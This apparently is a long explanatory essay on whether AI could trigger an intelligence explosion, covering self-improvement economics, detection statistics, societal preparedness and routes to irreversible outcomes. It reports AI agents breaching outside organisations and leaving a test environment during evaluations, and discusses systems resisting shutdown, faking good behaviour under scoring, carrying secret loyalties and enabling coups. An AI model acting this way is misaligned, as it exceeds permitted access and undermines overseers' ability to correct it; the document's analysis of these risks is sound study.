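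OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company judged this by its own metrics, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed still needed human intervention.

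METR, an organisation outside the companies, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks do not reliably measure anything longer. This ceiling is a serious problem for anyone watching for an explosion. Two models that both score "at least 16 hours" could be equally able or far apart, so the measure stops showing the rate of progress just when a change in that rate would matter most.

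### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues try to measure the loop directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when acceleration would become self-sustaining, with AI progress continuing to speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale.

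Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about a doubling of effort. A doubling of efficiency also raises a model's index score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must make AI useful enough to double research effort without more people or chips. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

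The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown convincingly that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI has since made them four times as productive, their productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. At the threshold rate, a 16-point rise would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

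Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also describes people's own tasks, and research needs more than labour. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, the return would be about 4 percent per point.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last nine points, the current return would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues cite the estimate and say newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

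The threshold is also uncertain. The 15 percent figure assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold gain per year, which covers all of AI development and not just the main training run. Using the tenfold figure in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. The threshold may also need to be corrected upward. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress and the threshold should be higher. "Not yet" is a reasonable reading of these figures, but they don't justify much confidence in it.

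Even a few months of real acceleration might be temporary rather than the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs. Overall efficiency doubles, then stalls until AI also improves the other process. Some parts also have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of the chip's maximum speed, it can only get twice as fast.

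The acceleration might also be confined to AI research and other work whose results can be checked quickly and automatically. Economic statistics would then show an explosion late, if at all.

### Research questions with no answer key

Most tests of automated AI research ask an agent to improve a known score. Agents already beat experts on some of these, for instance at speeding up the training of a small language model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a harder task: answering the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The findings were not yet public, so no agent could have learned or looked up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when data have drifted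 from what a model was built to handle.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, further credits for experiments and full internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

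The agents' main weakness was judgement. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small datasets, dropped them when early results were poor and fell back on weaker ones. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

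Specialists had trouble predicting these results. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. That estimate is compatible with two rejections, but nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck on problems they couldn't fix. The agents solved nearly all the problems they ran into.

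Two papers and five runs, including pilots, are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably doesn't explain them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

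Anthropic's own evidence on judgement is more favourable. When the company compared research decisions made by people and by its models, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. Both results can be right, because choosing a good next step is easier than noticing, days into a project, that the whole project needs a different approach.

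How much the failures matter depends on what frontier AI development consists of, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Agents that cannot write a good conference paper could still run the loop if most progress comes from improving known scores, but the loop still needs people if progress depends on new ideas about what to try.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, expects major improvements in AI to need new ideas from people for the foreseeable future. He accepts that AI systems can improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and keeps versions that score well. Some of its changes make it better at finding further changes. Klainerman compares such systems with attempts to make life in a laboratory. In seventy years of work, biologists have produced many of a cell's components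 but have not got them to sustain one another.

The comparison fits a loop with no people in it, which nobody has built. It fits a partly automated company less well, because staff can supply an essential part whose absence would kill a cell, and the company can still move faster than before. Klainerman's other challenge is harder to answer. Current systems optimise objectives that people give them, and he asks what objective would have led a machine to calculus or the theory of evolution. An intelligence explosion might not need ideas on that scale, since making years of ordinary progress in a few months would be enough. But that pace would last only as long as existing ideas had room for improvement.

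### How long it would take to notice

An explosion would begin as slightly faster progress in a field where results already arrive irregularly. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell acceleration from steady growth. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. The average wait between them stays the same if growth is steady, but shrinks by a fixed proportion with each improvement if progress is accelerating. The observer records a set number of waits and then makes a single decision about which is happening.

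Suppose each improvement makes AI software better by a fraction h. With the illustrative values that Chan and colleagues use for full automation, the logarithm of the arrival rate rises with each improvement by

ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1 + h)

The number of improvements that the observer needs is then approximately

n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)

where z depends on the acceptable chance of error. For a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, z is 1.645 and the first factor is 3.19. If each improvement is worth 10 percent, ℓ is 0.0372, the second factor is 8.98, and n comes to about 29.

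The formula is exact only in the limit of very small improvements. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30 improvements, because the chance of error is still 5.4 percent after 29 and falls to 4.5 percent after 30. The thirtieth arrives after 11.4 months on average, when the software is about 17 times as good as at the start and improvements are arriving three times as often. In the model, progress is expected to become infinite after 17.0 months.

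The evidence builds up quickly once it starts, since each new wait differs more from what steady growth predicts than the one before. Evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement shortens the waits by half as much, the observer needs only about 1.6 times as many of them. The size of the improvements makes a large difference to how much warning there is:

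| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to decision (months) | Average time left (months) | 90 percent range of time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

An observer gets plenty of data early on if progress comes in many small improvements, but may decide only when little time is left if it comes in a few big jumps. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer decides at about the point where progress in Chan and colleagues' example is already ten times faster.

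Li and colleagues chose conditions that favour the observer. She knows in advance the normal rate of improvement and the exact strength of any acceleration. Any acceleration starts at the beginning of her record, so she does not have to find the moment of change. She sees every improvement and when it arrived. All improvements are the same size, the waits between them are independent, and shortages of computing power or data never interfere. She also makes only one decision, whereas someone who ran the test after every improvement would have more chances to raise a false alarm and would need a stricter standard.

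Relaxing even one condition increases the number of improvements an observer must see. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that she needs about 1.6 times as many if she does not know the normal rate. For improvements of 10 percent, that would be about 46, the last arriving nearly 14 months in, with about three months left. If, as far as she knows, the acceleration could be of any strength, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a slight acceleration looks almost exactly like steady growth.

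Real observers also lack a clean list of improvements. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had written. Li and colleagues record that it withdrew three of them a day later, after someone found a sign error. The number of manuscripts is therefore not a reliable measure of the number of discoveries, and the same problem affects AI research. The normal rate of improvement isn't well known either. The published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from a 1.5-fold to a tenfold yearly gain in software efficiency, depending partly on the size of the models and how much of their development is counted, so a doubling of the pace could be hard to distinguish from the disagreement between estimates.

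The observer in the model knows only when improvements arrive, but an AI company could also measure how much each new AI model speeds up its researchers, or vary the number of agents that different teams use and compare the results. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking the share of research contributions that come from AI and the pace of efficiency gains. Most of these data exist only inside the companies, so outsiders would depend on what the companies report.

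Whether anyone notices in time also depends on how long a response takes. Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready in time with 95 percent probability. If improvements come as doublings, preparation has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In their example, the doubling time is already 4.5 months when full automation begins, so preparations started that day would miss the deadline in 14 percent of cases. They set the deadline at the moment of infinite progress, which real delays would prevent, so the figures do not predict how much time would actually be available. The figures do suggest that anyone planning a year-long response should not wait for statistical proof of an explosion.

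### Dated predictions

The most precise date anyone has given for a singularity is 13 November 2026, from von Foerster's population curve, in which population is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. The curve predicts that the population would grow from three billion in 1960, with 67 years left, to about two trillion with five weeks left. The actual number is about eight billion. The curve fitted past data well, but nobody could have told from that fit that the trend would break.

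Predictions about machine intelligence have been vaguer. Good thought in 1965 that someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about the earlier date, and the later one is still four years away. Kurzweil's date of 2045 is too distant to test, but his forecast of human-level AI around 2029 can be checked sooner. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil named an event as clear as a population going to infinity, so people may still be arguing in 2030 about whether Vinge was right.

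### Current forecasts

Recent forecasts disagree partly because they are about different events. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress, would become three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median answer of 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. This question is close to the speed claim because it concerns the rate of progress.

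Other forecasts are about automation. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously. Chan and colleagues say that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that a trend will continue, as von Foerster's date did, though over a much shorter period. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security, but a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast because companies have reasons to aim high.

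Someone could accept both Clark's 60 percent and the experts' 20 percent, because research could become automatic without becoming much faster. A system able to build its successor might take as long as people do, or might have to wait for more chips. Clark also made his estimate nine months after the METR study, and progress in between was rapid, so some of the experts might now give a higher figure. Clark can see work inside Anthropic that outsiders can't, but he has a stake in the company's success.

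## What would the transition demand of a society?

A fast AI transition would require a society to make decisions, build defences and supervise its machines much faster than any society has had to before. People began asking what a civilisation needs to survive its own technology well before AI research made the question urgent, and most early answers came from thinking about nuclear weapons.

### Surviving one's own power

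The sentence Ulam remembered is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought about accelerating technology, but von Neumann also wrote about it himself. In *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), he argued that human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities and don't speed up as machines do. Faster technology had therefore mainly let people do bigger things in the same time, over larger areas. Companies, armies and states grew, and their growth absorbed the tensions that technology caused. He thought that by 1955 this growth was reaching the limit set by the size of the Earth.

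Von Neumann saw the effect most clearly in war, where even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could now decide a conflict before the other side could devise a countermeasure. He argued that banning the worst technologies one by one would not help, because technologies depend on one another so closely that only ending all progress would work. People would instead have to make a long series of small, correct decisions, which would require "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

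Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. Nuclear arsenals did grow enormously, but no nuclear war followed. His main reason for hope was that humanity had come through similar tests before. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because only a species that had survived such tests could look back on them. By his own argument, humanity also faced the earlier tests while it still had room to expand.

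The astronomer Carl Sagan put more faith in limits. *Pale blue dot* (Sagan, 1994) imagines many planets whose inhabitants discover science and soon gain the power to alter their world. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. This is a conjecture, because the only civilisation we have observed is our own, and its outcome is still unknown. The lack of evidence for others is consistent with most civilisations destroying themselves, but equally consistent with intelligent life being rare. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes Sagan in 1978 calling despair on this point "quite premature".

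Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar, looked for evidence in human history instead. In *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* (Nazaretyan, 2009) he proposed a "law of techno-humanitarian balance": the more powerful a society's tools and weapons, the better its people must be at restraining themselves if it is to survive. He wrote it as

S = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

where S is a society's ability to avoid destroying itself, R is the quality of its cultural restraints and T is its technological power. If T grows and R does not, S falls. Technology also protects a society against droughts and invaders, so as it advances, more of the danger comes from inside.

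One of his cases is the arrival of iron. Bronze weapons were expensive, so small professional armies fought the wars and usually killed their captives. Cheap iron weapons let rulers arm the whole male population, and the old habits became deadly enough to threaten the states. Over the following centuries, thinkers from Greece to China developed ideas of conscience and personal responsibility, and conquerors learned to win populations over as well as terrorise them.

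Nazaretyan also estimated that wars killed 100 to 120 million people in the twentieth century, about 1 percent of everyone who lived in it, and roughly the same share in the nineteenth. Since weapons had become vastly more destructive, something must have held the killing down. But these figures show a level rate across the two centuries, and his claim of a long decline rests on much rougher evidence about earlier societies. Some of his numbers are hard to believe. He says the Thirty Years' War killed 80 to 90 percent of adult men in Central Europe, while historians usually estimate that the German lands lost well under half their population.

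The law also risks being circular. Nazaretyan had not settled how to measure R, so the only evidence that a society had enough restraint is that it survived. He conceded that the law's universality was still hypothetical. Even if the law is true, it doesn't predict how quickly restraint can grow. The response to iron took centuries, and when societies failed in the past, others carried on elsewhere. If von Neumann was right about the size of the Earth, a failure now could affect everyone.

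Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if doing so badly harmed them too.

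Bostrom's best evidence is that humanity was lucky with nuclear weapons. They need scarce materials and large industrial plants, but physicists had no reason to know this before they understood the science. If anyone could have made such a weapon at home, cities might not have lasted. Nielsen adds the example of William Leahy, a US admiral who knew explosives well and was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. These examples show that technologies that destroy civilisation by default, which Bostrom calls black balls, are conceivable, but they give no way of estimating how many remain to be discovered.

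Nielsen's term "recipes for ruin" refers to cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on what else exists. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and missiles are less dangerous if effective shields are developed first. So a society can sometimes make a discovery survivable by preparing a defence beforehand. Bostrom considered much stronger preventive policing and global government as solutions, but recognised that both could lead to tyranny.

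### A century in ten years

These arguments apply to any powerful technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what changes if AI compresses a hundred years of technological progress into ten. Their claim is broader than an intelligence explosion because it covers weapons, medicine and industry as well as AI.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. On the trends the paper describes, the amount of research that AI systems can do grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a system of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold. While AI's contribution is much smaller than the human one, it has little effect on how fast total research effort grows. Once the two are equal, the total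 starts to grow at something like the AI rate.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. In their cautious scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten-million-fold over the decade. Even when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, the growth in this scenario is still about a thousand times greater than required.

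That margin is less safe than it looks, because the extra allowance for experiments is a guess. If thinking and experimenting are strong complements, as thinking and computing power may be in AI research, no amount of thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine made none. But a century of progress confined to mathematics would not produce new pathogens or fleets of armed drones, and it would put much less strain on governments. Their case for a broad acceleration depends on AI also making experiments far more productive, through better design, simulation and eventually robots.

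The transition would differ from history simply running faster, because people would not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century's inventions arriving on schedule in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### What the speed would require

Decisions would suffer first. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his reply to the Soviet leader. His brother Robert later wrote that with only a day to decide, they would have taken a much riskier course. A society in a fast transition would therefore need either quicker procedures or decisions largely worked out in advance. Quicker procedures would weaken some institutions that are slow on purpose. For example, a court that ruled within minutes and allowed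 no appeal would do little to check anyone's power.

Defences would also have to keep pace with threats, even where AI helps both sides equally. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose that a dangerous new virus takes ten years of research to create, and that a vaccine takes one month to design and eleven to make and deliver. Society then spends one year in ten catching up. If AI makes both the virus research and the vaccine design ten times faster, a new virus appears every year, but the response only shrinks from 12 months to 11.1, so society spends more than nine-tenths of its time catching up. A defence that society builds once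 to protect against many threats, such as better air disinfection or a stockpile of protective equipment, avoids much of this problem.

The imbalance varies by field. In computer security, attack and defence are largely digital and could both move at the speed of AI, although Chan and colleagues note that defenders still have to work through human organisations. The order of discoveries also matters, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous if it arrives before adequate safeguards against misuse.

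Human oversight would get harder just as it became more important. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and lose the expertise to recognise them. Nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to supervise other AI systems, and recent generations have become harder to oversee. A system with the wrong aims could pass them on by interfering with the development of its successor. Oversight also conflicts with the need for speed, because the easiest way to decide faster is to let a machine decide, and then fewer people understand what it is doing.

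Good oversight would still not be enough. Nielsen points out that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it obeyed a dictator or a doomsday cult. Checks on power would have to survive as well, and those that exist today, between states, companies and branches of government, assume that no one can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. They also depend on cooperation. Even dictators need officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and automated replacements might not. (How lasting a seizure of power could be is a separate question.)

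Rival states would also have to avoid war. If one country expects AI to turn a rival's small military lead into a decisive one, it has a reason to strike or threaten before that happens, even if neither side wants a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same pressure for missile defence. A state that could block retaliation could safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival might attack before the defences were ready.

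Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the demands might be lighter. AI could surpass humans in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it surpassed them generally, which would give people more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow new technology even if AI advanced rapidly. AI could speed up safety research and help institutions respond. Capabilities could spread quickly enough to stop any one actor from getting far ahead.

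The last of these gets weaker as progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available AI models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the delay stayed at four months while progress became ten times faster, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

### Which problems can wait for better AI?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people need to do more than give superintelligence the right aims, because its help would come too late for many other problems. A natural objection is that nothing else will matter if its aims are wrong, and that it can deal with everything else if they are right. They accept that this holds for some problems. For example, there is little point in a large manual search for new drugs today if AI will soon make the search far cheaper.

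| Challenge | Can it wait for better AI? |
|---|---|
| New weapons and AI takeover | No. Either could arrive before AI that can protect against it. |
| Seizure of power by people using AI | No. AI well short of superintelligence might be enough, and the winners would then control the superintelligence. |
| Damage to public reasoning | Not entirely. Persuasive AI may spread before people have AI they trust to check claims. |
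| Ownership of resources in space | Not entirely. The last major treaty has lasted nearly 60 years, and new rules could also last. |
| Welfare and rights of digital minds | Not entirely. Early laws and habits could shape their treatment for a long time. |
| Advanced nanotechnology and ways of altering people's preferences | Mostly. Both will probably come late, when AI can help more. |

Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are available only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing towards superintelligence, and one has a 20 percent chance of ending up with all the power. Its leaders might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share. Once the race is over, the winner gains nothing by sharing, so any agreement has to be in place beforehand. It also has to be enforceable, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making a promise to share power credible is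 very hard.

Other solutions, such as negotiating a treaty or setting up an institution, take years even with excellent advice. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, so those in office when the transition starts may manage all of it. They would start with whatever they already knew about AI.

The argument for early preparation is strongest where people can describe the problem now. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the next hundred years would have missed many of the most important developments. Von Neumann believed that most first guesses about the effects of technology were wrong. A detailed law on digital minds might therefore need rewriting as soon as anyone had to use it. General preparations depend less on accurate predictions. One example is making sure that officials can use good AI tools, which civil servants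 doing sensitive work in the United States and Britain could not easily do in early 2025.

### How present societies measure up

A small test of two of the conditions, oversight and speed of response, came in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations without permission during security evaluations.

In OpenAI's case, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after the disclosure, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. METR and the AI safety group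 Redwood Research published an independent investigation on 26 August.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its cases. On 30 July it reported that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The public therefore learned of the breaches at least three months after the earliest evaluations.

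For an ordinary security breach, a response within days and an independent report within weeks would be respectable. But in a transition where AI progressed ten times faster than it does today, the 37 days between OpenAI tracing the attack and the independent report would contain about a year of progress at today's pace. Investigators could be explaining the behaviour of systems that the company had already replaced. However, OpenAI did not need the full explanation to act, and investigators with better AI tools might work faster too.

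Outsiders learned about these incidents from the companies and a victim. Chan and colleagues found that current reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what companies must report, so outsiders might not have learned of an incident that stayed inside a company. The incidents also provide little evidence about the other conditions, because nobody had to vaccinate a population, stop a coup or persuade a rival state not to strike first.

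### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that societies will face such rapid change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions can shape it as they adopt it, and don't need a theory of superintelligence to do so.

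They separate steps that forecasts often merge. A laboratory develops a new AI method, a company turns it into a product, and people then learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. The first step can be very fast without speeding up the last. Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Hospitals, banks and power companies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators get involved.

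If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the conditions above become easier to meet. Institutions have years to decide, because a new model's effects spread gradually. Oversight becomes a matter of engineering and management, and they expect a growing share of human work to be supervising AI. They also distinguish a system's ability from its power. A very able system is dangerous only if people give it the means to act or fail to prevent it from getting them, so people can stay in control by limiting its access, monitoring it and keeping ways to shut it down.

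Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever the source. Better email filters and bank checks, for example, protect people from fraud whether or not the criminal used AI. They are wary of keeping powerful models in a few hands as a safety measure, because this concentrates power, creates single points of failure and leaves everyone else less practised at defending themselves. Bostrom's worry about black balls, technologies that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents them, leads towards the kind of central control they are wary of.

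Some evidence from inside AI companies fits their view. At Anthropic, productivity has grown far less than the amount of code, partly because people still have to review what Claude writes. If the companies that understand AI best face such friction, a hospital or a ministry will probably face more.

Members of the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). One of their objections is that AI doesn't spread like electricity. Nobody has to rewire a building to use a chatbot, and many professionals started using one at work before their employers had a policy on it. The objection is fair about first use but weaker about reorganising institutions, which was also the slow part of electrification.

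Some dangers can arise before adoption, which is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. An AI company can use a new system for its own research long before selling it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an internal evaluation, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks offered no protection. Attackers can also skip the approvals and committees that slow down a careful institution. In the vaccine example, slow adoption makes things worse because it delays the defenders more than the attacker.

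Narayanan and Kapoor have answers to part of this. They argue that attackers face practical obstacles too, and that defenders can often use the same tools first, as when a software company finds and repairs a flaw before release. The Hugging Face attack was also, in their terms, a case of agents having too much power to act, a problem for which they recommend tighter limits on access. The attack did not become a catastrophe, but it shows that a leading company failed to keep those limits in place, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for control assumes that companies will usually do so.

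The two camps later found that they agreed on more than the titles of their work suggest. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project, lists their shared views. They agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence, able to do essentially everything people can do, would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought such a system was unlikely to arrive soon. The dispute is therefore more about what to expect over the next few years than about what a society would need if progress accelerated sharply.

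Many preparations make sense on either view, whether change takes three years or thirty. They include monitoring for new pathogens, secure software, limits on what AI agents can access and outside scrutiny of AI companies. The disagreement matters most for failures from which a society could not recover. Societies usually become resilient by recovering from failures and fixing their causes, as airlines and their regulators have done after crashes, and they could not do that after a failure of this kind.

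## What could become irreversible, and how?

Most disasters leave survivors who can rebuild, and most bad governments eventually fall. An outcome of the AI transition would be irreversible only if it left nobody able to rebuild, or if something kept the survivors from changing course. Writers on AI risk describe four main ways this could happen: people could lose control of AI systems that have the wrong aims, a small group could use AI to seize power, people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them, or smaller harms could add up until society collapses. Each route depends on at least one step that nobody has yet shown to be likely.

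### Loss of control to misaligned AI

A misaligned AI system is one whose aims differ from those its developers meant it to have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about such systems for about two decades, gives the bleakest account of where they could lead. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues in four steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at human ability and will probably pass it quickly.
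2. Superintelligence will very likely behave as though it has goals.
3. Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.
4. Building superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

In support of the first step, MIRI cites Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Machines also have a hardware advantage, since transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Go is a convenient example because a program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won, while much research has no such score. But this is more a reason to doubt how quickly AI would pass human ability than whether it would.

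The second step follows because customers want systems that can finish long projects. Such a system has to notice obstacles and work around them, which looks the same from the outside as wanting the project finished. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did this on a small scale when they left their test environment to pursue a task that humans had set.

The third step concerns training. Developers reward a modern AI system for good behaviour instead of writing goals into it, and training strengthens whatever inside the system produces that behaviour. A system whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get high scores can behave identically as long as someone is scoring them.

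*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out two ideas that support the last step. The first is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final aim, so a more able system isn't necessarily kinder. The second is that almost any final aim gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. In an example that a standard textbook credits to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Such a machine would also resist correction, because it can't finish the proof if someone switches it off. If it could outthink everyone who tried to correct it, people would not get a second attempt.

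The third step is the weakest. Goals can be slightly or badly wrong, and a system that cared about people among other things might leave them alive and even well off. Today's systems mostly do what people ask, so training must get a good deal right. The usual reply is that good behaviour under supervision is poor evidence of what a system would do once people could no longer stop it, which nobody can safely test in advance.

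MIRI concludes that with anything like current methods "the expected outcome is human extinction", which requires high confidence in each of the argument's four steps. A reader who gives each step a 90 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a 66 percent chance that all four hold. At 70 percent each, the chance falls to 24 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes in support, has called a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number, but has also said he actually thinks the risk is above 50 percent.

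### Seizure of power by a small group

People who try to seize a country need others' help. In August 1991 hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to take over the government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove a leader's need for cooperation from soldiers and officials. AI systems that replace them could be loyal to one leader instead of to the law. Developers could build a secret loyalty into a system that others then adopt, and that system could pass the loyalty on to successors it helps design. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning strategy, breaking into computers and designing weapons. Whoever controls the most capable AI could gain control of armed force, and then establish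 a regime that needs nobody's consent. Such a regime could be permanent, because it would have no generals or police chiefs who might turn on it.

The case that someone could use AI to seize power is weakest at the step from controlling AI to controlling armed force. The head of an AI company commands no army, and could turn AI-controlled weapons on a government only if armies had already put AI in charge of them. Rival companies and states would also have capable AI. A president who already commands an army would face fewer obstacles, so much depends on who controls the AI and how automated the armed forces have become.

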